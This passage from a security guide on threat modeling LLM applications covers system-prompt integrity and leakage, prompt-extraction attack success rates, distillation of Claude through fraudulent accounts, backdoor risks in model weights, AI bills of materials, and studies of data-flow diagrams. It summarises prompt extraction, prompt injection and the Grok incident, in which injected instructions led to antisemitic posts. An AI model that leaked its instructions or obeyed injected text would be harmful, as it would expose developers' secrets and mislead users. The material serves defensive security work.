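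Publishing a prompt can help protect its integrity, because outsiders may notice a bad change. But this works only if the published text matches what the model receives. On 7 July 2025, an update to other code added old instructions to Grok's input, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The update was live for 16 hours, and Grok posted antisemitic remarks. xAI blamed several lines, including one that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison found that this line had never appeared in the published prompts, which xAI was updating by hand, and suggested publishing each new prompt automatically when it goes live.

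The kettle shop's level 1 diagram shows the system prompt coming from a single configuration store. In July, Grok's harmful instructions came in through a different piece of code, so a team that guarded only the store would have missed them. Just before sending each request, the shop could compute a hash of the developer's part, a short value that changes if the text changes, and compare it with the hash of the approved version.

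However, the prompt change may not fully explain what happened. Willison (2026) quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who argued that a small change to the prompt wouldn't push other companies' models that far. If so, the prompt exposed a weakness already in the model, and stricter control over the prompt would not have fixed it.

### Whether the prompt should be secret

OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control. One of its examples is a bank's chatbot whose prompt contains a daily transaction limit of $5,000. A customer who reads the prompt learns nothing useful if ordinary code enforces the limit, but if only the prompt enforces it, the model might approve a larger transfer even when nobody has read the prompt. OWASP adds that attackers can work out many of an application's rules just by using it.

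The prompt should therefore contain no passwords or keys, and permissions belong in ordinary code, as GTKlondike argued. If an agent's tasks need different levels of access, OWASP recommends using several agents, each with only the permissions its task requires.

Some rules are hard to move out of the prompt. In its June 2026 safety framework, xAI (2026) lists system prompts, along with training and filters, as one way to enforce its basic policy on refusing requests. Whether a request is harmful depends on its meaning, which a database permission can't assess. A prompt seems a reasonable extra layer here, provided nothing disastrous happens when it fails.

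The argument for secrecy is mainly commercial. OpenEvidence, which makes an AI tool for medical professionals, sued three competitors in 2025. According to the law firm Troutman (2025), OpenEvidence alleges that a competitor posed as a medical professional and tricked the model into disclosing its system prompt, which the company calls the "crown jewels" of its product. A good prompt can take months of testing to write, and a rival who copies it avoids that work.

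In the United States, the law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Troutman asks whether a prompt can still qualify if the model outputs it. Pathway Medical, which OpenEvidence sued over trade secrets, argued that sending prompts through a public interface is lawful reverse engineering, according to JD Supra's *Defending the Algorithm*. OpenEvidence dropped the suit in October 2025 after another defendant, Doximity, bought Pathway, so that suit left the question unanswered. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence planned to pursue the same allegations against Doximity. Doximity had already asked the judge to dismiss the case against it, accusing OpenEvidence of using the courts to stifle competition, according to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al* (2025).

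Secrecy may also have some security value, since a prompt tells an attacker which tools and limits an application has. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, measured this on a chatbot running GPT-4o. A simple prompt injection worked 13% of the time, while an attack that included a copy of the system prompt recovered by their best method worked 77% of the time. But the two attacks were also worded differently, and much of the gain probably came from the wording, because the attack still worked 41% of the time with a copy from the worst method, which recovered almost none of the prompt's important terms.

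### How often prompts leak

A team that wants to keep its prompt secret should expect it to leak. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested 200 applications on each of six commercial platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store and ByteDance's Coze. Of the 1,200 applications, 1,064 leaked their prompts, with rates between 81% and 93.5% on each platform. When the developer couldn't confirm a leak, the researchers counted it only if at least seven of ten attempts produced consistent output and two reviewers agreed.

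About 52% of the leaked prompts included an instruction not to reveal them, so such instructions often fail. Their success rate is unknown because nobody can check how many unleaked prompts included one.

Every leaked prompt revealed how the application worked. A few contained things that should never have been there:

| What the leaked prompt contained | Share of leaking applications |
|---|---|
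| Details of tools and workflows | 5.1% |
| Private documents from the application's knowledge base | 4.7% |
| The developer's personal details, such as a home address | 2.9% |
| Access secrets, such as API keys | 1.6% |

The last row represents about 17 applications, including a popular travel planner whose prompt contained the developer's key to a map service. Following OWASP's advice would have left those developers with much less risk, even at the same leak rate.

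In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models known prompts and measured how closely the extracted text matched them in meaning, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The average was 0.72 without any defence and 0.68 with an instruction not to reveal the prompt. A much longer instruction describing known attacks lowered it to 0.59. At that level, an attacker would still learn a good deal, though probably not the exact wording.

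They also report successful extraction from all 41 commercial models they tried, but this evidence is weaker. They didn't have the real prompts for most of these models, so they counted an extraction as successful if repeated attempts agreed, even though matching answers can still be wrong. Six of the 41 models never named the right company as their developer.

Zheng and colleagues could compare their results for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with prompts that other people had extracted from the software customers install. If an application includes its prompt in a download, anyone can read it without asking the model. The diagram should show that copy on the user's side of the trust boundary.

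Length and hidden output make a prompt harder to extract, but developers shouldn't count on them to protect it for long. Li and colleagues found that an existing extraction technique did steadily worse as prompts grew from about 100 tokens to more than 4,000, and worse again when users could see only the final answer. But on one agent that operates a phone, their new method recovered 77% of the prompt's key terms, while five earlier methods recovered none.

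### Who holds the weights

Many inventories could list "model weights", but what an application's owner must protect depends on how the application gets its model.

The kettle shop rents a model through a provider's interface, so the provider holds the weights and the shop can't leak or inspect them. The shop has to protect its access key and the setting that selects which model its code calls. If the provider changes the model behind the same name, the assistant may behave differently even though the shop's systems haven't changed. The shop should record which version it tested and, where the provider allows it, keep calling that version.

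If the shop instead runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the weights are a file that anyone can download. xAI's GitHub page, for example, lists the Grok-1 release next to the repository of Grok's prompts. The weights, published in March 2024, are a 318-gigabyte download, according to Willison. A thief would gain nothing by copying the shop's file, but someone who replaced it could plant a backdoor like the one in Intel's advertising example. The shop should limit who can write to the file and compare its hash with the one the publisher provides. A matching hash shows that nobody altered the file after publication, but the model could still have been trained on poisoned data.

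Secrecy matters again if the shop fine-tunes a model (trains it further) on its own data, such as old support chats. The result may be a full set of weights or an adapter, a much smaller file of adjustments that software applies to the original model. Models can memorise parts of their training data and later output them. An adapter might therefore hold a customer's address in a form that a search for addresses wouldn't find, and deleting the original chat wouldn't remove the address from the adapter.

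Like embeddings, the adapter needs the same protection as the most sensitive text that went into it. If the original model is public, anyone who steals the adapter can run the shop's version. Anyone who can question the model may also be able to get memorised text out of it, so a model trained on staff-only records shouldn't answer customers' questions. If the shop fine-tunes through a provider, the provider may hold both the adapter and the training data, and the diagram needs a store for each on the provider's side of the boundary.

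### Sixteen million exchanges with Claude

Distillation means training one model on another model's answers. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accuses three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission, through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

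| Company | Exchanges | Abilities targeted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, understanding images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It says the companies used resellers that controlled large networks of accounts, and that one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. The totals average roughly 700 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily exceed.

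On a data-flow diagram of Anthropic's service, each of these exchanges is a customer's question and the model's answer. The weights sit in a data store and leave it only to run the model. Encrypting that store wouldn't have helped, because the model's abilities were copied through its answers, which are what Anthropic sells. The term "indirectly inspect" from Intel's method fits this, but a team would apply it only if it had thought of the model's abilities as an asset separate from the weights file.

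xAI's framework does separate the two. It describes encryption, access controls and monitoring to stop anyone from transferring the weights, and other measures against large-scale distillation of reasoning traces, the text a model produces while working through a problem.

Per-account limits do little against someone who can open thousands of accounts, so the provider has to look for patterns across accounts. Anthropic says it has built tools to do this, shares what it learns with other companies, and checks some types of account more strictly. It is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training. The companies distilling Claude can adapt too. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

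Answers can also reach a rival through an honest customer. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) summarizes a news report about Anthropic's later claims. It says that labs bought users' transcripts from resellers and used illegally obtained API keys, and that Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to a single operation by Alibaba. A shop that buys cheap access to Claude from a reseller could be supplying training data without knowing it.

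### What the accused companies' defenders say

Anthropic says it identified the three companies with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. Its post doesn't include the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attribution. Anthropic also uses the findings to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China, which it already supported.

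In a June 2026 letter, Anthropic accused Alibaba of distilling Claude. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Chen and Zhang (2026) report that Alibaba hadn't answered the newspaper's request for comment. They quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said distillation was widely used and called the accusation an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

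The following month, the Trump administration accused Moonshot of illegally using Anthropic's technology to build its main model. China rejected the accusation and said its AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that some researchers also objected, citing a lack of evidence, and that some credited the model's own technical innovations.

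In an advisory on 8 September, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of model distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the published figures don't measure how much China's AI industry relies on distillation. Anthropic's February counts are good evidence that suspicious accounts obtained a great many answers, but they are weaker evidence of how useful those answers were to whoever collected them, and they don't show how much any rival model improved.

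For the owner of an application, the priorities for prompts and weights are roughly these:

| Asset | Secrecy | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Low for security if it holds no secrets and enforces no permissions; possibly high for business | High: one change can affect every answer | Moderate: keep an approved copy to restore |
| Weights behind a provider's interface | The provider's concern; abilities can also leak through answers | High, but the owner can only record the version and retest | High: depends on the provider and the owner's account |
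| Open weights run locally | None: anyone can download them | High: a replaced file could contain a backdoor | Moderate: keep a spare copy in case the publisher withdraws the model |
| Model or adapter fine-tuned on private data | High: it may reveal its training data, through the file or its answers | High: protect the training data as well as the file | High: the owner may have the only copy |

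## AI bills of materials and the rules that ask for an inventory

The kettle shop's inventory now has rows for its prompts, models, embeddings, access tokens and logs. If someone keeps these in a spreadsheet, it will be out of date the next time a developer updates a library or adds a tool. Many software companies handle this problem in ordinary programs with a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a program's components that their build tools regenerate with every release. When researchers find a flaw in a library, the company can search its SBOMs for products that contain it. An AI bill of materials extends the list to models and datasets.

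### What CycloneDX and SPDX record

The two main open formats are CycloneDX, from OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) defines version 1.7 of CycloneDX, and OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, from March 2026, explains how to describe a model in it. The main fields cover:

- the model's name, maker, supplier, licence and version, with an address that points to an exact copy
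- a "model card" with the architecture, training datasets, test results, intended uses, known limitations and environmental costs
- accompanying files, such as the tokenizer (which splits text into the units the model reads) and the prompt template
- the hardware, software and steps that the maker used in training

Models on Hugging Face often have no version number, so the guide uses the commit hash instead, an identifier that changes whenever the files change. A bill of materials that describes a model is called a machine-learning bill of materials. One that describes an application lists the application's models among its components.

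SPDX divides its fields into profiles. According to *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025), the AI and Dataset profiles came out with SPDX 3.0 in April 2024. The AI profile covers a model's origins, architecture, training, risks and energy use, as well as how the application uses the model. The Dataset profile covers how the data was prepared, its characteristics and how to get it. It requires each dataset to have exactly one declared licence, which the supplier states, and one concluded licence, which whoever compiles the bill of materials believes applies.

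The formats overlap a good deal. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) compared SPDX 3.0 with CycloneDX 1.6 and found that both had places for a model's name, version and licence. Only CycloneDX had a clear place for a hash of every file, and neither had one for the publisher's signatures or for quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. The CycloneDX 1.7 guide now gives each quantized file its own entry.

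Both formats are about to change. OWASP CycloneDX announced version 2.0 for fall 2026 and expected Ecma to approve it in December. SPDX (2026) released a first candidate for version 3.1 in January, warning that some features might change, and had not announced a final version by 9 September.

### An entry for the shop's assistant

Suppose the assistant uses one rented model, one embedding model, one vector store and two tools. One tool looks up orders, and the other asks an outside courier where a parcel is. A shortened CycloneDX 1.7 file might look like this, with made-up names and versions:

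```
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "version": 12,
  "metadata": {
    "component": {"type": "application",
                  "name": "kettle-assistant", "version": "3.4"}
  },
  "components": [
    {"type": "machine-learning-model",
     "name": "rented-model", "version": "2026-09-14",
     "properties": [{"name": "kettleshop:dfd", "value": "P2"}]},
    {"type": "machine-learning-model",
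     "name": "embedding-model", "version": "7c1e09a",
     "properties": [{"name": "kettleshop:dfd", "value": "P3"}]},
    {"type": "application",
     "name": "vector-store", "version": "2.8.1",
     "properties": [{"name": "kettleshop:dfd", "value": "D1"}]}
  ],
  "services": [
    {"name": "order-status", "x-trust-boundary": false,
     "properties": [{"name": "kettleshop:dfd", "value": "P4"}]},
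    {"name": "courier-tracking", "x-trust-boundary": true,
     "data": [{"flow": "bi-directional",
               "classification": "delivery details"}],
     "properties": [{"name": "kettleshop:dfd", "value": "E2"}]}
  ]
}
```

The models and the database program are components, and the tools, which the assistant calls, are services. The field `x-trust-boundary` records whether a call to the service crosses a trust boundary. The shop invented the property `kettleshop:dfd` to hold the identifier of the matching element on the data-flow diagram.

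The number 12 is the list's revision number. Under Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard*, it goes up whenever a person or a program modifies the list. A full file would also contain licences, model cards and the software libraries, and the libraries would probably take up most of the space. The file should also list the model provider's interface as a service, since customers' messages cross a trust boundary there.

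### Assets that don't fit

| Asset | What the formats can record | What has no standard place |
|---|---|---|
| Rented model | Name, maker, version | Whether the provider has changed it |
| Embedding model | Name, version, hash of the file | Little, if the shop runs it |
| Vector store | The database program; the contents, as a dataset | Who can add passages |
| Tools | Name, provider, kind of data | What each tool may do, and who must approve it |
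| System prompt | A file with a version and a hash | Who approved each change |
| Memory | The program that stores it | Which notes it holds, and who caused them |
| Logs | The logging program | Who can read the entries, and when the shop deletes them |

The system prompt can be listed in a bill of materials because components in OWASP CycloneDX can be configurations as well as software. Memory and logs fit badly because a bill of materials describes things that change when somebody releases a new version, while memory can change with every conversation.

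The shop could put the missing facts into custom properties, as it did with the diagram identifiers. Its own programs could then use them, but another company's software couldn't interpret them. It seems simpler to keep two linked documents. The bill of materials would list the parts and versions, which a program can collect, and the inventory would list the owners, access rights and likely harm, which somebody has to decide.

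Bills of materials may soon have a proper place for tool permissions. OWASP CycloneDX says that version 2.0 will record which tools an agent may call, where it needs a person's approval, and what it has done. The new SPDX candidate is less specific, but *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) lists new profiles for services and operations. These might suit rented models and tools better than a format built around software packages.

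### Who asks for an inventory

Under the fifth of the 13 principles in the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), developers, system operators and those who control the data must keep "a comprehensive inventory of their assets (including their interdependencies/connectivity)". A plain list of parts wouldn't satisfy this, because the inventory must also show how the parts connect and depend on each other. The kettle shop would count as both a developer and an operator because it builds and runs the assistant.

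The whole Code is voluntary, but it distinguishes requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should"). The inventory is a requirement, as is logging what the system and its users do. Keeping a record of changes to system prompts is only a recommendation, though such a record would have been useful in the Grok incident.

The European standards body ETSI turned the Code into a technical specification in April 2025 and a full European standard that December. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) repeats the inventory requirement almost word for word. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any that conflicted with it, but that deadline did not apply to companies that use AI. Estonia's catalogue entry for the standard, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists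 no related directive or regulation. A company could still be bound by the standard if, for example, a customer wrote it into a contract.

The most detailed official list of what an AI bill of materials should contain comes from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), in which the seven countries' cybersecurity agencies worked with the European Commission. Its guidance, published in May, groups the minimum contents into seven clusters: the bill of materials itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. The group asks for the bill of materials' author, date and version, and the stage of development at which the author made it. The group considered including a system's level of autonomy, which would help show how much damage a compromised agent could do, but left it out.

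Under asset inventory, OWASP's *LLM AI Cybersecurity & Governance Checklist* (2024) recommends that organisations catalogue their AI services, tools and owners, and include AI components in their SBOMs. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) has published minimum contents for all SBOMs, including those for AI software, and notes that AI and cloud services may need more.

| Document | Does it bind anyone? | Status in late 2026 |
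|---|---|---|
| UK government's Code | No | The government plans to update it to match the ETSI standard, but lists no update since January 2025 |
| ETSI standard | Not by itself | In force as a European standard; the deadline for national adoption has passed |
| G7 Cybersecurity Working Group guidance | No | Published in May 2026 and open to additions |
| OWASP checklist | No | Voluntary guidance |

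None of these documents can force the shop to keep an inventory, but a law might require some of the same information. *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), from the law firm Morgan Lewis, contrasts the voluntary G7 guidance with parallel duties under the EU AI Act, which will be binding once they take effect. It suggests that following the guidance could help companies meet some of those duties.

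### How complete the lists are

The largest study of AI bills of materials suggests that most of them would leave a security team with a lot of unanswered questions. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, took 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each and ran an OWASP program that generates a CycloneDX file from a model's public page. The program also gives each file a score out of 100:

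$$\text{score} = P \sum_{i=1}^{5} W_i \, \frac{f_i}{F_i}$$

Here $f_i$ is the number of fields present in category $i$, $F_i$ is the number that could be present, and $W_i$ is the category's maximum points. $P$ is a penalty for missing important fields. The points in the last column follow from the study's averages.

| Category | Maximum points | Average share of fields present | Average points |
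|---|---|---|---|
| Required structure | 20 | 100% | 20.0 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% | 8.0 |
| Basic facts about the model | 20 | 82% | 16.4 |
| Model card | 30 | 20% | 5.9 |
| Links to other sources | 10 | 68% | 6.8 |

These add up to 57, and penalties brought the average score down to 54.3. No model scored above 68.7. Even these scores are inflated, because the first 20 points are for things like the format name and a serial number, which the program fills in itself.

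About 73% of the files named a licence and 39% named a dataset, but only 17% mentioned technical limitations and 10% had a safety-risk assessment. Nearly every file had a description, so a team that checked only whether the field was filled would have missed that just 211 of the 97,940 descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

Some of the gaps probably come from the program. Not one file stated the model's intended use, and it is hard to believe that no publisher had described it. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the program's extraction rules may affect which fields appear. But publishers clearly make a difference too. Among models that linked to a research paper and named a dataset, 49% of the files mentioned technical limitations, compared with 7% among models that did neither.

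A developer can get better information by generating the list while building the system. *AIGen* (2026) describes a tool that takes structured facts from the development process and uses an LLM to write the rest in SPDX format. In a preliminary trial on eight projects, the tool was accurate on the structured facts but did worse on the written descriptions.

The Hugging Face study covers lists that researchers generated for public models, so it doesn't show how well companies document their own applications. The kettle shop knows which tools it installed and could list them all, but for its rented model it depends on what the provider publishes.

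### Linking the list to the diagram

A perfect parts list wouldn't have revealed EchoLeak, because the mailbox, search service, model and browser all belonged in the system and the danger came from the path between them. The G7 guidance partly addresses this with a "System data flow" element, which can either describe each flow's source and destination or just link to a description. OWASP plans to go further in CycloneDX 2.0, with machine-readable descriptions of data flows, trust boundaries and threat models that teams can move between tools.

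The shop doesn't have to wait for this, because its file already has diagram identifiers. A short program can compare the identifiers in the file with those on the diagram and report any that appear in only one of them. The example file and the level 1 diagram disagree in both directions:

- The diagram has a conversation store, a configuration store, an orders database and a log, but the file has no entries for them.
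- The file has courier tracking and a separate embedding model, but the diagram has neither.

The missing log is the most worrying, given what happened at DeepSeek. Courier tracking also matters, because it brings another company's text into the model's input through a flow nobody has drawn.

The identifiers also help when a part changes. If the order-status tool gets a new version, the shop can look up P4 and review flows 8 to 11. Some entries need more than one identifier, as when a team draws the model twice, once for calls with strangers' text and once for calls without it. Comparing the two documents won't reveal a part missing from both, such as a provider's background service that the shop doesn't know about.

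### When a provider changes the model

Suppose the provider replaces the rented model but keeps the same name. The arrows on the diagram and the name in the inventory are still correct. The shop can't compute a hash of the weights because it doesn't have them. In such cases, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group tells authors to mark the hash as unknown, and to do the same with the version if the producer doesn't supply one. These entries are accurate, but if they are "unknown" both before and after the replacement, the inventory doesn't show that the model changed.

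The shop's test results are now out of date. If the old model ignored instructions in product reviews in 99 of 100 tests, the new one might do better or worse. The new model might also write tool calls slightly differently, so the application code fails to read them. After an incident, the shop may be unable to tell which model produced a harmful answer.

If a hosted embedding model changed without notice, the vector store would still hold embeddings from the old model, while customers' questions would get embeddings from the new one. Embeddings from different models aren't comparable, so the search could return irrelevant passages without any error. The shop would have to compute new embeddings for every stored passage.

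The UK Code requires operators to tell users before they update a model, which the shop can't do if its provider hasn't told it about the update. The Code's advice to model developers is more useful here, but it isn't mandatory. It recommends that developers test a major update as if it were a new model and help operators prepare for changes, for example with early access and interfaces that let customers choose a version.

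If a provider doesn't offer fixed versions, the shop can run the same small set of tests every day. These should include ordinary questions, requests that need each tool, and a review with a harmless planted instruction like the one about rhyming. A model's answers vary between runs, so the shop should look for changes in how often the tests fail, not differences in wording. It can record the date of the last successful run in the model's inventory row and log any version name the provider returns with each answer. The tests will miss changes in behaviour they don't cover.

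## Tests of whether the diagrams find threats

Drawing a diagram and keeping it consistent with an inventory takes staff time, but few researchers have tested whether this work helps people find threats. The main experiments on diagrams used conventional software without language models, and the studies of LLM applications are small or measured something slightly different.

### Students with and without a diagram

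Schneider, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues (2024), in *How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis*, gave 24 master's students in Hamburg security questions about two Java web applications. Each application consisted of many small services that call one another, which makes the code hard to survey. The students always had the source code and a short written description. In one of two weekly sessions, they also had a DFD annotated with features such as encryption, with links from its items to the corresponding code. One group had the DFD in the first week and the other in the second, and students worked on a different application each week.

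Students did six tasks, such as finding which services a component connects to, whether those connections are encrypted, and which service handles authorization. They averaged 6.75 points out of 9 with the diagram and 4.79 without it, a statistically significant gain of 41% (p = 0.0025), and took about the same time with or without it. Most of the gain came on questions they could answer by reading the arrows. On the question about connections, the average score doubled, from 0.875 to 1.75 out of 2. The diagram hardly helped students find the authorization service, which the code calls "auth_server".

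The students also had to point to code that supported each answer, and the diagram didn't improve their scores on this. Those who used the links for most tasks scored 315% higher than those who seldom used them, but this may overstate how much the links helped. The students chose whether to use the links, and the more careful ones may have used them more. The researchers also marked the evidence mainly by comparing it with those same links, so a student who copied one would usually be marked right.

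None of the tasks involved finding a threat. A student could correctly report that a connection was unencrypted without considering who might listen in. The diagrams also described finished code, down to port numbers, whereas a team designing a new assistant has to draw its diagram from plans.

Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, used a task closer to real threat modeling. They gave 98 students in two countries a list of threats, some real and some invented, and measured how well the students told them apart. Some also received a sequence diagram, which shows the order of events. Students who had both diagrams rated the DFD as more useful, but it had no significant effect on their accuracy.

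These participants were students. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2024) plans a similar experiment with practitioners and reports a pilot with 41 master's students. Each student judged ten real and ten bogus threats to two common programming tasks, updating code on GitHub and deploying software on Kubernetes. The last column below is calculated from the published averages.

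| What students had besides the description | Real threats accepted, of 10 | Bogus threats accepted, of 10 | Correct judgments, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 | 3.1 | 14.3 |
| A DFD | 6.0 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| Advice from an LLM | 9.4 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
| Both | 8.1 | 7.4 | 10.7 |

Each group had about ten students, so the ranking could easily change in a larger study. Mbaka and Tuma concluded only that the DFD had no strong effect in either direction. The LLM was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now very old, and every student who used it took its first answer.

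The Hamburg results are broadly consistent with these. A DFD seems to help people learn how an unfamiliar system fits together, but there is no good evidence yet that it helps them judge a threat someone else has written down. None of these experiments measured whether a DFD helps people think of threats themselves, which is a different skill and the one teams most need a diagram to help with.

### What the standard elements leave out

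Sion, Yskout and colleagues (2020), in *Security Threat Modeling*, a position paper without an experiment, argue that plain DFDs contain too little information for the job. They like the notation's simplicity, and they agree that it copes well with different levels of detail and doesn't tie a team to any technology. But they identify four things it leaves out:

- Precise security concepts. A trust boundary can mean a difference in privilege, an assumption about where the attacker is, or just that some programs run on the same network.
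- A description of the data. An arrow has only a label, so the reader can't tell whether two arrows carry the same data, whether it is sensitive, or whether the recipient will treat it as data or as code.
- Dependence on lower layers. An application may rely on encryption that other software provides, and a note saying "encrypted" doesn't explain who provides it.
- Deployment, meaning which machine or network each process runs on.

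Sion and colleagues use a hospital's record system as their example, and they illustrate data treated as code mainly with SQL injection, in which a database runs an outsider's text as a command. A programmer can prevent this by passing the text to the database separately from the command. A model's context window has no such separation, so the missing distinction between data and code is more serious for an LLM application than for the software they had in mind.

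They want a richer language designed for threat modeling, and accept that it would be harder to learn. Sion also co-wrote a paper that year with Shostack and others. Schneider and colleagues describe that paper as opposing new groups of DFD elements because they might make the diagrams less accessible. The two positions are compatible if teams add notes to the existing shapes. The Hamburg diagrams had such notes, so the 41% gain is evidence for annotated DFDs and may not apply to plain ones.

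### Three methods on one company's system

The studies described so far all concern conventional software. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, July 2026) applies three methods to an LLM application from a small or medium-sized company. The application reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and produces market reports tailored to each customer. Its DFD has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities.

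The researchers analysed only the parts that use an LLM. They list four such processes, which handle PDFs, handle validated emails, prepare customer records and write reports, though elsewhere in the paper they count three LLM-assisted processes. To choose the methods, they searched the literature in June 2025, found 337 papers and narrowed them down to eight. The three methods they picked all start from some form of DFD but represent AI assets differently.

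Ericsson researchers developed AIaaS, from *Threat Modeling of AI-as-a-Service Framework* (2024), with AI services in future 6G phone networks in mind. It keeps the ordinary DFD and sorts assets into four groups (data, model, environment and process), with STRIDE threats and possible remedies listed for each. A prompt has no group of its own and would presumably count as data.

ADMIn ("Attacks on Dataset, Model and Input") uses a drawing similar to a DFD, but organises the analysis by whether an attack targets the dataset, the model or the input. Each target has a list of attacks, which the team compares with the processes and flows on its drawing.

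ThreatFinderAI, by von der Assen and colleagues, has diagram elements for AI assets such as prompts and pre-trained models. The tool helps the team connect these assets to attacks from public collections, including MITRE ATLAS, a knowledge base of attacks on AI systems. In the tool's original evaluation, participants used it to recreate a threat model that security experts had made of an AI healthcare platform.

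Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues compared the results with OWASP's list of the top ten risks for LLM applications. They marked one category, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, as not applicable to this system, which left nine.

| OWASP category | Meaning | AIaaS | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | The model follows an outsider's text | – | Found | Found |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Private data leaks | Found | Found | Found |
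| Supply chain | A part from another organisation is unsafe | – | – | – |
| Data and model poisoning | Someone corrupts the data or the model | Found | Found | Found |
| Improper output handling | Other software uses the output unchecked | – | – | – |
| Excessive agency | The model can do more than it needs to | – | – | – |
| System prompt leakage | The developer's instructions get out | – | – | – |
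| Misinformation | The output is wrong and somebody relies on it | – | – | – |
| Unbounded consumption | Requests overload the system or run up its costs | Found | Found | Found |
| **Total of nine** | | **3** | **4** | **4** |

The paper credits ThreatFinderAI with the broadest support. ThreatFinderAI found the same four categories as ADMIn, but in more places. Counting each category once for every process or flow it affects gives 21 for ThreatFinderAI, 18 for ADMIn and 15 for AIaaS.

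A category counts as "found" if the researchers could match at least one threat from the method to it. Nobody tested whether an attacker could carry out these threats, so the numbers don't show how many real weaknesses each method found. The researchers did the matching themselves, though they left out doubtful cases.

The gaps would matter for an attack like EchoLeak, which needed both a prompt injection and a browser that fetched whatever image address the answer contained. A team using ADMIn or ThreatFinderAI on Copilot would probably have flagged the injection, and perhaps the risk of private data in the answer. Judging by these results, though, neither method would have led the team to ask what the browser does with the answer.

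### The diagram or the catalogue

A method can miss a threat because the diagram omits the place where the threat would occur, or because the threat isn't in the method's catalogue, the list of threats the team checks. A better diagram can fix only the first problem.

Prompt injection is the clearest example of a threat that the team could have found from the diagram but that the AIaaS catalogue leaves out. AIaaS and ADMIn covered the same four processes, and ADMIn flagged prompt injection at all four. The AIaaS catalogue concentrates on STRIDE and on older attacks against machine learning, such as reconstructing training data.

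For each of the five threat categories that all three methods missed, this table gives a verdict on whether any flow listed in the paper could carry the threat. The verdicts are inferences from that list.

| Missed category | What the diagram contained | Likely cause of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Improper output handling | Flows carrying processed emails and reports out of the LLM processes | Mainly the catalogue, though the flows don't show what the recipient does with the text |
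| Misinformation | The flow that carries customers' reports | Mainly the catalogue, though nothing shows who checks a report |
| System prompt leakage | No listed flow into the four processes carries a system prompt | Both: ThreatFinderAI can draw prompts but still missed the leak |
| Excessive agency | What each process does, but not what it is allowed to do | Both |
| Supply chain | No elements for software libraries or the packages that contain them | Both |

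Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues also find that neither the catalogues nor the drawing rules explicitly cover the supply chain. They suggest extracting supply-chain parts automatically from code and bills of materials.

A direct test would change the catalogue but keep the diagram the same. Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) came close in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*. They gave the same diagrams to Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which applies STRIDE, and to their own ThreMoLIA, which has an LLM write the threats and supplies it with several catalogues, including MITRE ATLAS and OWASP's list for LLM applications.

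The targets were two applications deliberately built with security flaws for training. VulnBank, an imitation bank, has 63 known vulnerabilities, ten of them in its AI customer support. AzureGoat, a cloud application, has seven. Neither threat-modeling program received the list of flaws. An expert counted a flaw as covered if at least one threat described it or the condition that made it possible.

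| Program and material | VulnBank, of 63 | AzureGoat, of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's tool | 35 | 4 |
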